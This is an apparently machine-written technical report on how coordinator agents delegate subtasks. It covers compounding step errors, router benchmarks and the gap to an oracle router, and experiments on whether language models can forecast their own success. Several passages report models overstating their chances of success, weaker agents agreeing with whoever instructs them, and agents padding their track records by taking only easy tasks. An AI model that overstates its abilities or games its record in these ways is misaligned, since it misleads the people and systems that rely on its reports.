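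These results are about worst cases and problems of growing size. A coordinator with ten subtasks and a known table of success rates can usually find the best assignment, or one very close to it, with ordinary software. The weak point is the accuracy of the table. Khosravi and Huo tested whether an assignment would still be best if each chosen model were as bad, and each alternative as good, as the evidence allowed. With the uncertainty they measured on real data, only 1 of 210 assignments passed. They also show that overestimating every model by the same amount on one kind of work leaves the assignment unchanged, while overestimating one model on every kind of work can change it. Their study is about companies assigning models to recurring work, but a coordinator that overrates a small model it tends to choose makes the same kind of error.

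### Small errors multiply

Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which needs the previous result, and a worker completes each step with probability 0.95. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 0.90 per step, it succeeds only about 35% of the time. A five-point error in one estimate rarely matters for a single handover, but a coordinator that assumes 0.95 at every step when the true figure is 0.90 will expect the plan to work more often than not, when it will actually fail about two-thirds of the time.

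Searching for the best plan makes such errors more likely. If each of five workers has a 90% chance of success at every step, and the coordinator's estimate for each is equally likely to be five percentage points too high or too low, the estimates are right on average. But in 31 cases out of 32, at least one worker is rated at 95%, and the coordinator picks that worker. For a plan with ten such steps, the coordinator expects a success rate of about 58%, but the true rate is 35%. More candidates give it more overestimates to choose from.

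The 60% figure assumes that steps fail independently. If all the steps fail in the same runs, perhaps because one misread requirement spoils everything, the job succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps fail in the same run, it succeeds 50% of the time. Coinciding failures therefore raise the chance that a chain without backups succeeds. But they do harm when the coordinator passes failed work to a second worker with the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues warn that using workers that are too similar makes failures coincide.

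Checks between steps make the outcome less sensitive to the estimates:

| | 0.95 per step | 0.90 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without checks | 60% | 35% |
| Success rate if a check after each step catches 80% of failures and the coordinator fixes them | 90% | 82% |
| Average attempts at steps, with one perfect check at the end and a full restart after failure | 16.7 | 28.7 |
| Average attempts at steps, with a perfect check after each step | 10.5 | 11.1 |

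The last two rows assume that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Overestimating the worker adds 72% to the planned work if the only check is at the end, because each failure throws away ten steps, but it adds only 6% if every step is checked. Ten checks at 15 cents each cost $1.50, so checking every step makes sense only if the steps are expensive or a failed job does a lot of damage.

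### Finding out along the way

A coordinator often doesn't learn how hard a subtask is until a worker tries it. The script that reproduces the invoice bug might show that the date function is correct and the error comes from a time-zone setting in the database. The planned two-line fix would then be useless, and the remaining steps would need different tools and perhaps a different model.

*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) studies a simple version of this problem. The number of tasks and the total budget are known in advance, but the difficulty of each task is unknown until it arrives. The router may retry a task only a limited number of times. Before each call, it can take into account the current prompt, any failed answers and the money left.

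Suppose a coordinator has two subtasks and can use the strong model, which always succeeds, on only one of them. The cheap model has a 60% chance of succeeding on the first. Its chance on the second is equally likely to be 90% or 20%, and the coordinator learns which only after the first is finished. If it uses the strong model on the first subtask, both succeed 55% of the time. If it saves the strong model for the second, both succeed 60% of the time. If it knew the second subtask's difficulty in advance, it could reach 75%. No plan, even one revised along the way, can make up the 15-point difference, because the coordinator must choose a model for the first subtask before it learns how hard the second is.

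Replanning does help with the work that remains. In Cui and colleagues' system, the controller reads the workers' results after each turn, then revises the plan, repairs a failed part or gives the final answer. Ruan and colleagues go further and decide only the next subtask each time.

Tomašev and colleagues list external reasons to replan, such as new instructions, a service outage, a price rise or a more urgent task, and internal ones, such as a slow, unresponsive or overspending worker or a result that fails a check. The coordinator can then adjust the worker's settings, choose another worker or divide the whole job again. But switching workers wastes unfinished work, and a task can pass back and forth between two barely adequate workers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods before reassignment to prevent these repeated switches.

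### What is an estimate worth?

If advance knowledge is so useful, the coordinator could read more before deciding. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a way to decide how much thinking is worthwhile. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies their idea, the value of computation, to language models:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − value of the best action now − cost of thinking.

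If no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

Suppose a subtask costs $1 if the coordinator does it, a cheap agent's attempt costs 25 cents, and the check is perfect. The cheap agent's chance of success is either 90% or 10%, and the coordinator thinks both are equally likely. Delegating costs 75 cents on average, including the cost of redoing failed work, so the coordinator should delegate if it can't learn more. If it knew the true chance, it would delegate at 90%, for an average of 35 cents, and do the work itself at 10%, for $1. That would lower the overall average to 67.5 cents. Knowing the true chance is therefore worth 7.5 cents, which pays for Fable to read about 9,400 tokens of new text, or a few files of code.

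If the coordinator used the earlier check, which misses 20% of failures, and each missed failure cost $10, it would keep the task by default, and the value of perfect knowledge would rise to 23.5 cents.

For some subtasks, reading enough to judge the difficulty is most of the work. To find out whether the invoice fix is easy, the coordinator has to locate the date function and see which parts of the program rely on it. If that takes 90 cents of a $1 job, the coordinator can finish the fix itself for another 10 cents, which is less than a cheaper agent's attempt and a check would cost. Delegating then saves no money, even if the estimate is accurate.

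*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves a limit on how much estimating can be worthwhile. Under the best policy, the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If each look at the code costs a cent, the coordinator in the first example should take no more than 7.5 looks on average. A particular run may need more, and the paper gives a case in which the best policy can keep computing for any length of time.

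A simpler policy considers only whether the next look is worthwhile on its own. Hay and colleagues show that it tends to stop too early, because reading one file may not change the decision even when reading two would. Russell and Wefald had already found that this shortcut does not hold in general in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). Even so, a program that used it to play the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions.

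Choosing which options to examine is also hard. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it is NP-hard when effort is limited, even if each evaluation is a single step with two possible results. A coordinator that worked out the ideal amount of thinking could therefore use more computation than it saved. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that for a good reasoner, perfect control of its thinking would probably be worse than no control, and that some control can be better than either. This suggests that a coordinator should take a quick look and apply a rough rule.

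### Learning from workers' results

The alternative to reading is to let a worker try and to record the result. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each trial costs money but also gives information about the next one, so a handover can be worthwhile even if it loses money by itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model succeeds at nine subtasks in ten, and a 90% chance that it succeeds at only one in ten. At the prices above, trying it once loses 7 cents on average. But if the model is good, it will save 65 cents on every later subtask of the same kind, so a trial may be worthwhile if twenty more such subtasks are coming.

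A few trials can give a misleading estimate of a worker's success rate. In a standard model that Hay and colleagues use, the estimated rate after *s* successes in *n* trials is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A worker with a true success rate of 70% will fail its first two attempts in 9% of cases. Its estimated rate is then 25%, which is no better than break-even, and a coordinator that stops using the worker will never find out that the estimate was too low.

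Measuring accurately how often each agent succeeds at each kind of subtask is expensive. With twenty agents and six kinds of subtask, there are 120 success rates to measure. Measuring a rate of about 90% to within five points either way takes roughly 140 trials, so the whole table takes 16,800 trials, or $4,200 at 25 cents each. Even a five-point error matters in a long job, because a job with ten independent steps succeeds about 60% of the time if each step has a 95% success rate, but only about 35% of the time if each has a 90% rate. When a provider updates one of the five models the agents run on, a fifth of the table is out of date.

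Broader skill categories need fewer trials to estimate an agent's success rate, but they hide weaknesses in particular skills. *SkillOrchestra* estimates each agent's success rate on each skill and chooses how finely to divide the skills based on the controller. A weaker controller may mistake a logic problem for a numerical one and send it to the wrong specialist, so it can do better with one broad category for both.

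The records of a working system can also mislead. Khosravi and Huo describe how a cheap model can look good because it was given the easier requests. And when a ten-step job fails, the final result doesn't show which worker was at fault. Cui and colleagues address this in training by passing part of the final reward back to each turn. They also hide the workers' names and reshuffle their labels for every training episode, so the controller has to judge workers by what they do.

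### Passing context

For every handover, the coordinator also has to decide what to tell the worker. Ruan and colleagues describe how it can go wrong by sharing so much that the worker has to pick through irrelevant material, or by leaving out something essential.

Sharing a lot of text needn't cost much. If the coordinator has 60,000 tokens of search results, the harness can copy them to Haiku, which can read them for 0.6 cents. Having Fable write them out again would cost $2.40. But a small model may follow the wrong lead in so much text. A 1,000-token summary is easier to use and costs 4 cents to have Fable write, but to write a good one, the coordinator has to know what will matter before the work starts.

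Splitting a job into more subtasks makes each one easier, but it also adds briefs and reports in which information can be lost. Suppose one sub-agent writes a test file with dates in day-month order and another writes a script that reads them in month-day order. Both pieces may pass their own checks, but the test still gives the wrong answer when they are combined. Ten subtasks form 45 pairs, any of which could have a mismatch like this. A coordinator can prevent this one by adding a sentence about the date format to both briefs, but only if it anticipates the problem.

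### What a delegator must assess

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind combine many of these considerations in a framework for delegation between AI agents and people. They list eleven characteristics of a task that a delegator should consider. These include the task's complexity, cost and duration, how critical it is, how uncertain its outcome is, and what resources and limits apply. The others are how easily someone can check the result, whether mistakes can be undone, how much background the task requires, and how subjective success is.

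The delegator also has to assess the worker. A good track record is not enough, since an agent can build one by accepting only easy tasks. The framework also requires current information, such as the worker's load, its remaining budget, how full its context is and whether it is passing work on to others. The delegator needs an accurate view of its own abilities too, because it always has the option of doing the task itself.

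In aviation, large differences in rank and experience can lead to errors, and the same may happen between AI agents. A highly capable coordinator may assume that a weaker agent has abilities it lacks, and give it a task that is too hard or a brief that leaves out too much. The weaker agent may accept anyway, because models tend to follow instructions and to agree with whoever gives them. Nothing corrects the coordinator's overestimate before the work begins, and in a long plan even a small overestimate is harmful.

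Their main safeguard is to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise to keep dividing it until someone can verify each part. This works better for the search and the script in the invoice example than for the fix. They also propose a "complexity floor" for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks. Negotiating, checking and deciding can take more effort than such a task is worth, so the agent should skip the whole procedure and act directly.

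The paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence that agents following the framework would delegate better. Under the framework, the delegator should also obtain concrete estimates of each worker's success rate, but the paper doesn't show how accurate such estimates can be.

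## Benchmarks that predict difficulty from the text of a task

The cheapest way to estimate how likely a worker is to succeed is to read the task and look up how the worker did on similar ones. Developers of routers have tested this idea on a large scale by having every model in a pool answer thousands of queries and storing the grades in a table. A router trains on part of the table. For each remaining query, it picks a model after seeing only the text, and its score is the grade stored for that model's answer. Nobody has to run the models again, so comparing twenty routers costs little more than testing one.

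A small example shows the two scores to which researchers compare a router:

| Query | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The best single model, A, scores 60%. The oracle router, which uses the grades to choose a model for each query, scores 80%. A real router has only the text of the queries, so it can beat A only if it sends query 4 to B and loses less on the other queries than it gains on that one.

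### How a router estimates success

Most routers first turn the query into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a small neural network, the encoder, computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A nearest-neighbour router keeps the embeddings of all its training queries. For a new query, it finds the *k* training queries with the closest embeddings and uses each model's success rate on them to estimate how likely that model is to succeed. Suppose the ten training queries closest to the request to reproduce the invoice bug are about other date errors, and Haiku succeeded on seven of them and Fable on nine. The estimates are then 0.7 and 0.9, and the router weighs them against the models' prices using the rule of quality minus *λ* times cost.

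A larger *k* makes these estimates more precise, but it also includes queries less similar to the new one. Some routers instead group the training queries into clusters with similar embeddings, determine in advance which model does best in each cluster, and send a new query to the model chosen for the nearest cluster.

A trained classifier replaces the lookup with a formula. In the simplest version, the router multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into an estimated probability, *p*, that the model will get the task right. Each model has its own set of weights. During training, the program compares each estimate with the stored grade and applies a penalty of −ln *p* if the model was right and −ln(1 − *p*) if it was wrong. For an estimate of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22 if the model was right and 1.61 if it was wrong. The program then adjusts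 the weights to reduce the total penalty. Larger classifiers put more layers between the embedding and the estimate, and some also adjust the encoder, which researchers call fine-tuning.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it places students and exam questions on a common scale. Bulut's equation for agents on SWE-bench Verified is its simplest form. A common extension gives each question two numbers instead of one:

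P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With *a* at 1.5, the formula gives these probabilities:

| | Easy question (*b* = −1) | Hard question (*b* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (*θ* = 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.18 |
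| Strong model (*θ* = 2) | 0.99 | 0.68 |

An examiner can calculate *a* and *b* from many students' answers, but a router has no answers to a new query, so it must predict both numbers from the query's embedding. If the prediction is poor, the rest of the formula is useless.

The formula suits delegation because it shows where a small model is nearly as good as a strong one. But if each model has a single ability number and *a* is always positive, the formula gives the stronger model a better chance on every question. A router that uses it this way can save money, but it can't identify questions that the weaker model would answer better. Multidimensional versions give each model several abilities, such as one for mathematics and one for code, and each question a separate weight for each ability.

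### Small gains over the best single model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, recorded about 391,000 graded answers, which they round up to over 400,000, from 33 models on 21 datasets. They used one pool of 20 small models with around 7 billion parameters each and another of 13 flagship models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each pool had its own set of questions. Routers trained on 70% of the questions and chose models for the other 30%. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

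| | Small models | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| Best single model | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Oracle router | 91.6 | 85.7 |

The best router closed 17% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle in the small pool, and 13% in the flagship pool. In both pools it did slightly worse than a fixed list of the best model for each dataset. The router may therefore have learned little more than how to tell mathematics from code or trivia.

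More elaborate routers did no better. The best router for small models, Avengers, sorts queries into 64 clusters and trains no neural network. It scored 71.94%, while MODEL-SAT, a router with about 14 billion trainable parameters, scored 71.88%. Replacing Avengers' 7-billion-parameter encoder with one about 300 times smaller lowered its score by less than a point.

RouteLLM's results are especially relevant to delegation because it chose between just two models, GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B. It scored 67.7% on the test questions and cost $111, while GPT-5 alone scored 66.0% and cost $126. On eight of the ten datasets, its score was within 0.6 points of GPT-5's, which suggests that it sent nearly all of those questions to GPT-5. Its gains came from the other two datasets, which contain short factual questions and open-ended requests. HybridLLM and FrugalGPT, two other routers with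 the same pair of models, scored 57.6% and 59.7%.

Avengers-Pro, a version of Avengers that takes cost into account, could match GPT-5's accuracy for up to 31.7% less money. The oracle, which picks the cheapest model that answered each question correctly, would have spent $23 in total. Perfect knowledge of difficulty would have cut the cost by more than 80% and raised accuracy by 20 points, although part of that advantage comes from luck.

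### A plateau

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routers on five benchmarks of this kind, using the same training and test queries for every router and up to six encoders. The leading routers were almost level:

| Benchmark | Best router's accuracy | Spread of the top five, in points | Hard queries | Share of the oracle gap on hard queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
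| RouterBench | 80.4% | 0.04 | 13.2% | 64.1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 68.4% | 0.07 | 14.0% | 64.8% |
| EmbedLLM | 67.5% | 0.52 | 43.2% | 80.7% |
| R2-Bench | 82.1% | 0.23 | 16.0% | 68.0% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 86.9% | 0.21 | 8.5% | 53.3% |

The top five routers differed by 0.22 points on average, and none of the differences that Lu and colleagues could test was statistically significant. Nearest neighbours, one of the simplest methods, came within 0.4 points of the best router on every benchmark. But the best combinations of router and encoder still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

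On RouterBench, IRT-Router, which uses item response theory, scored exactly 80.27% with four of the six encoders, and TagRouter, a classifier, got the same score with three. In those cases, both routers probably sent every query to the same model. The best router scored only about a tenth of a point higher.

Lu and colleagues call a query hard if at most three models, or at most 30% of the pool where that is more, answered it correctly. On Nine-by-30k, which they built with nine models, the hard queries are those that one, two or three models answered correctly. For 34% of these queries, the nearest-neighbour router picked a model that had answered correctly. Picking at random would succeed between 11% and 33% of the time, depending on how many models were right.

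The gap is concentrated in hard queries partly because a router is unlikely to pick a wrong model when eight out of nine are right. But the routers also failed because they picked much the same models on hard queries as on all the others, favouring whichever model had the best overall record, while the models that were right on hard queries varied far more. When two routers were compared, they chose different models on up to 70% of queries, but each did better than the other on about as many of those queries as it did worse.

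Lu and colleagues increased the number of training queries from 23,027 to 302,371, used an encoder about three times as large and fine-tuned it. Together these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers only slightly, by 1.24 points to 69.4%, still 13.3 points below the oracle. Individually, the larger encoder added 0.13 points, fine-tuning 0.42 and the extra data 0.47. Nearest neighbours also reached 69.4% with the extra data and the larger encoder, without fine-tuning.

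Lu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is predicting from a task's text which models will get it right. They suggest giving the router part of a model's attempt, which would make the router more like a cascade.

### How much of the gap is real?

The oracle's score includes lucky guesses. GPQA, one of the datasets Li and colleagues used, consists of hard science questions with four possible answers each. If 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 99.7% of the questions. In the pool of small models, the best one got 59% right and the oracle got 97%. Some of that difference must come from lucky guesses, and no router can predict which model will guess correctly.

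Luck matters even without multiple choice, because language models normally generate text partly at random and may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering a query correctly. A router will be right half the time, whichever model it picks. If the models' errors are independent, at least one of them will be right 75% of the time, so the oracle's score is 25 percentage points higher than any router could achieve.

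*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) works out this difference in general. On a query that *n* models answer correctly with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the most that a router can expect is the highest of these probabilities. With independent errors, the oracle can expect

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The paper estimates both quantities from 30 answers by each of 11 open models to every question. Luck gave the oracle an average advantage of 0.4 points on GSM8K (school mathematics), 3.5 points on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. On GSM8K, the best single model averaged 96.3%, a perfect choice of model for each question would average 99.0%, and the oracle would average 99.4%. Luck therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the gap between the best single model and the oracle on GSM8K. But a perfect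 choice requires knowing each model's exact chance of answering each question correctly, and the paper does not show that any router could learn this.

Luck's share of the gap also depends on how good the router is. The oracle's expected score on GPQA-Diamond is 87.8%. Luck would make up 40% of the remaining gap for a router that scores 75%, and 65% for one that scores 80%. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which router it refers to.

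Random variation in models' answers can also make a router's training data unreliable. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) reports that when each model answered again, the best model for a query changed 97% of the time on GPQA and 64.5% of the time on MATH-500. Many of these changes may be harmless, since the best model changes easily when several are equally good. But a router that learns from one answer per model will treat many chance differences between models as real differences in ability.

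Lu and colleagues tested whether such accidents could explain their plateau. They collected ten answers from each model to each of the 5,000 test queries in Nine-by-30k and counted a model as right on a query if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of the original 14.3-point gap.

A majority vote removes only some of the luck, though. Suppose nine models each have a 40% chance of answering a query correctly and their errors are independent. No router can do better than 40%. An oracle that picks from one answer per model will find a correct one 99% of the time. If it picks from the majority results of ten answers per model, it will still find a correct one 81% of the time. The ten-answer check makes it unlikely that single lucky answers explain most of the gap, but each model's success rate over the ten answers would have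 given a better estimate of what a router could gain.

The gap may also shrink as models improve. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, measured it in a pool of two strong reasoning models, which each scored 96.1%, and an older type of model, which scored 76.2%. An oracle that always picked the best model for each question would have beaten Nano, one of the reasoning models, by only 1.27 points. Luck added at most 0.6 points to the oracle's score. Asking Nano three times produced at least one right answer about as often as asking all three models once. In a pool like this, routing can still save money, but it can hardly improve accuracy.

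Grading adds another source of error. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) compared a language model's grades with those from exact matching against the answer key. The two methods differed by 13 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 10.3 points on MedQA, a medical one. A router trained on one set of grades may therefore choose models that are wrong according to the other.

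### How far does the type of task go?

If most of the real gap came from broad differences between kinds of task, a coordinator could close most of it by looking up the task type in a simple table. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, had 14 models answer 294 questions in English, Korean and Hindi. The models were much newer than those in LLMRouterBench and included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered every question twice with identical settings, and 5.4% of the grades changed between runs even with the randomness setting at zero.

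Lee counted a model as right on a question only if both its answers were right, which removes many lucky correct answers. By that standard, the best single model, Opus 5, got 245 questions right and the oracle got 274, a gap of 29. Using one fixed model for each of seven task types, such as mathematics, coding and calling tools, gained 21 of those 29 questions. Seven of the other eight were coding problems, the kind of work that coding agents delegate. Choosing by language as well as task type gained two more questions.

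These figures are probably too favourable. For each task type, Lee picked the best of 14 models on 42 questions and then scored it on the same questions, so some models won by chance. Each type also came from a single dataset, which makes the types easier to tell apart than the subtasks of a real job. In LLMRouterBench, choosing the best model for each dataset closed only 22% of the gap for small models and 16% for flagship models, even though the choice was made with the results already known. Part of the difference between the two benchmarks may come from answers that were correct by luck, which Lee's rule excludes and LLMRouterBench counts, but the model pools and questions also differ.

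Lee's table is nevertheless cheap and easy to use. Routing with a version that also took prices into account got 262 questions right for $3.33, while Opus 5 alone got 245 right for $7.69. In the studies by Lee and by Li and colleagues, much of what a router could learn from the text was the type of task.

### Single questions and real subtasks

Almost all of these benchmarks consist of questions that a model answers once, without tools. LLMRouterBench has some harder material: 500 tasks from SWE-Bench and 278 from τ²-Bench, in which a model talks to a simulated customer and calls tools. Together they make up 6% of the questions for flagship models. On these tasks, routing gained nothing over using the best model for each dataset:

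| | SWE-Bench | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best model for the dataset | 35.3% | 69.5% |
| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 35.2% | 68.1% |
| Oracle router | 66.0% | 93.6% |

The SWE-Bench results may be weak evidence about coding agents. GPT-5 solved only about 16% of the tasks and cost about 5 cents per task, so it probably wrote each patch without searching the code at length or testing repeatedly. The benchmark also has only one result per model for each task, so it can't show whether a small model that failed would have succeeded with a better harness or another tool, or whether it could have done the searching and testing for a stronger model.

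A router's accuracy in choosing models is also an incomplete measure of how useful its estimates are for delegation. Suppose a small model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while a frontier model succeeds on 97% and 90%. A router that maximises accuracy will send every task to the frontier model, so it will do no better than that model alone, even if it can tell easy tasks from hard ones perfectly. A coordinator with the same estimates could give all the easy tasks to the small model and lose only two percentage points of accuracy on them.

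Lu and colleagues report a measure that tests the estimates more directly. For each query, they compared every model that was right with every model that was wrong and counted how often the router gave the right one a higher estimate. With nearest neighbours, this happened in 67% of pairs on Nine-by-30k and 89% on R2-Bench, compared with 50% by chance. But a router can score above 50% just by identifying which models are better overall. A coordinator with one cheap worker has to compare different tasks for the same model, which this measure doesn't test. Lu and colleagues also scored routers on accuracy minus cost, and the leading ones again had almost the same scores, but those scores don't show how well the estimates separate easy tasks from hard ones.

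More fundamentally, the wording of a subtask may not show how hard it is. A text-only router would give "Find the function that computes due dates" the same difficulty estimate whether the accounting program has twenty files or twenty thousand, and whether it has one such function or six with confusing names. A coordinator that has already listed the project's folders and opened a few files can tell these cases apart.

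## Experiments on whether models can forecast their own success

Instead of training a router, a developer can ask a model how likely it is to complete a task. Asking takes little compute, and the model can take into account what it has already read, such as an error message or the project's files. Both the coordinator that delegates a subtask and the worker that receives it need to estimate their own chances. If the coordinator can't do the subtask itself, redoing a worker's failed attempt won't help, and it should turn to a person or a stronger model. A worker should report when a subtask is beyond its ability, because refusing wastes far less work than failing.

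### Forecasts before starting

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4 and the Claude Sonnet models from 3.5 to 4.5. Newer models have since superseded all of these. In the first experiment, each model read 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated its chance of solving each in a single attempt. The prompt told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a costly mistake. The model then attempted the tasks separately.

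Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking tasks by likelihood of success. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking. Claude models were a partial exception. As they became more capable, their overconfidence fell steadily and their ranking, as measured by AUROC, seemed to improve, although most still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

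Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its forecast. The results therefore apply to quick judgements, and a coordinator that reasons before forecasting might do better.

Overconfidence persists in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged 98.5% across 123 answers, of which 83% were right. The model gave these ratings after answering, so they are not forecasts.

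Forecasts that are much too high can still help in choosing which tasks to attempt. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a frontier model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The average forecast was 62%, but the model resolved only nine conjectures, or 10%. The forecasts still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model resolved two of the 42 conjectures it had rated below 60% and three of the nine it had rated at 80% or more. A mathematician who could afford only nine attempts would have done better to use those top nine than to choose at random, which would have yielded about one result.

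### The contract game

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract was a coding task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it did the task and learned the result, and all earlier contracts stayed in its context. On average, half the tasks were ones every model had solved before, and half were ones every model had failed. On average, a model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing, while one that accepted only the tasks it would solve would earn $4.50.

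GPT-4.1 accepted contracts at almost the same rate throughout, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Their rankings of the tasks improved only slightly, so most of the gain came from accepting fewer contracts. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the tasks in the half it rates highest. If it accepts everything, it earns nothing, but if it accepts only that half, it earns 20 cents per contract offered. The models raised their own thresholds after seeing their failures, which is the remedy for poor calibration described earlier.

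Every model remained overconfident. After failing about half the tasks they had tried, they all still forecast an average chance of success above 50%.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given these inflated estimates. For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold in the estimated chance of success above which it accepted contracts, and let that threshold vary with the money won or lost so far. The thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They also showed that the models were averse to risk. An agent that cared only about average profit would accept any contract with a better than 50% chance of success. A model that requires 80% weighs losing a dollar four times as heavily as gaining one, because it treats a 20% chance of the loss as offsetting an 80% chance of the gain. Cautious models can still make poor decisions if they give themselves a 90% chance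 of success on tasks they will fail.

The game is easier than real delegation in one respect, because it included only tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed. A model could therefore do well just by recognising which tasks are hard for models in general. A coordinator also has to decide about tasks that some agents can do and others can't.

### Forecasts during a task

In the third experiment, ten Claude and OpenAI models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Most models' forecasts did not improve as they learned more about the task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on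 tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly grew on tasks they would fail. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent did the work, and another agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the first would succeed. Before the work began, the second agent could search and read the project's files but not run code. A coordinator that looks around a project before delegating is in much the same position.

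| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Average forecast a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average forecast three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| AUROC three-quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

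Even with access to the files, the agents ranked the tasks only a little better than chance. The figures are also imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's first AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75. The forecasts fell during the work, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A coordinator that stopped every run whose forecast had dropped would therefore also stop runs that would have succeeded.

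The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment became more confident as they worked, while Opus 4.5 became less confident in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differed in their models, tasks and questions. Barkan and colleagues asked a model about its own progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to review a partial run for signs of confusion.

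Forecasts made during a task can also appear more informative than they are. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a single score for all steps mixes foresight with task difficulty and how far the run has progressed. Suppose easy runs finish within ten steps, while hard ones last sixty and mostly fail. An agent that lowered its forecast slightly at every step would score above 0.5 without judging how well its work was going. Barkan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by calculating AUROC separately for each step.

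### Small models overestimate themselves most

A coordinator's workers are usually smaller than the models in these experiments. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large open model, with two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B (a version of Qwen further trained on command-line tasks). The models estimated their chances of success from the task description alone, and the study measured their true success rates over 32 attempts per task. The tasks came from TBLite, a set of 100 command-line tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89.

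| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: average forecast | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| TBLite: actual success rate | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| TBLite: overconfidence, in points | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: average forecast | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual success rate | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence, in points | 15 | 24 | 41 |

Qwen's forecasts of its own success were higher than Tmax's on both benchmarks, although it succeeded less often. A coordinator that chose the model with the higher forecast would therefore tend to pick the weaker worker. On one task, Qwen and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

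On TBLite, Qwen forecast an 80% chance of success on average but succeeded 42% of the time. With the earlier prices and a check that misses 20% of failures, a coordinator relying on that forecast would expect to pay $0.81 per task but would actually pay $1.87, nearly twice the $1 cost of doing the task itself.

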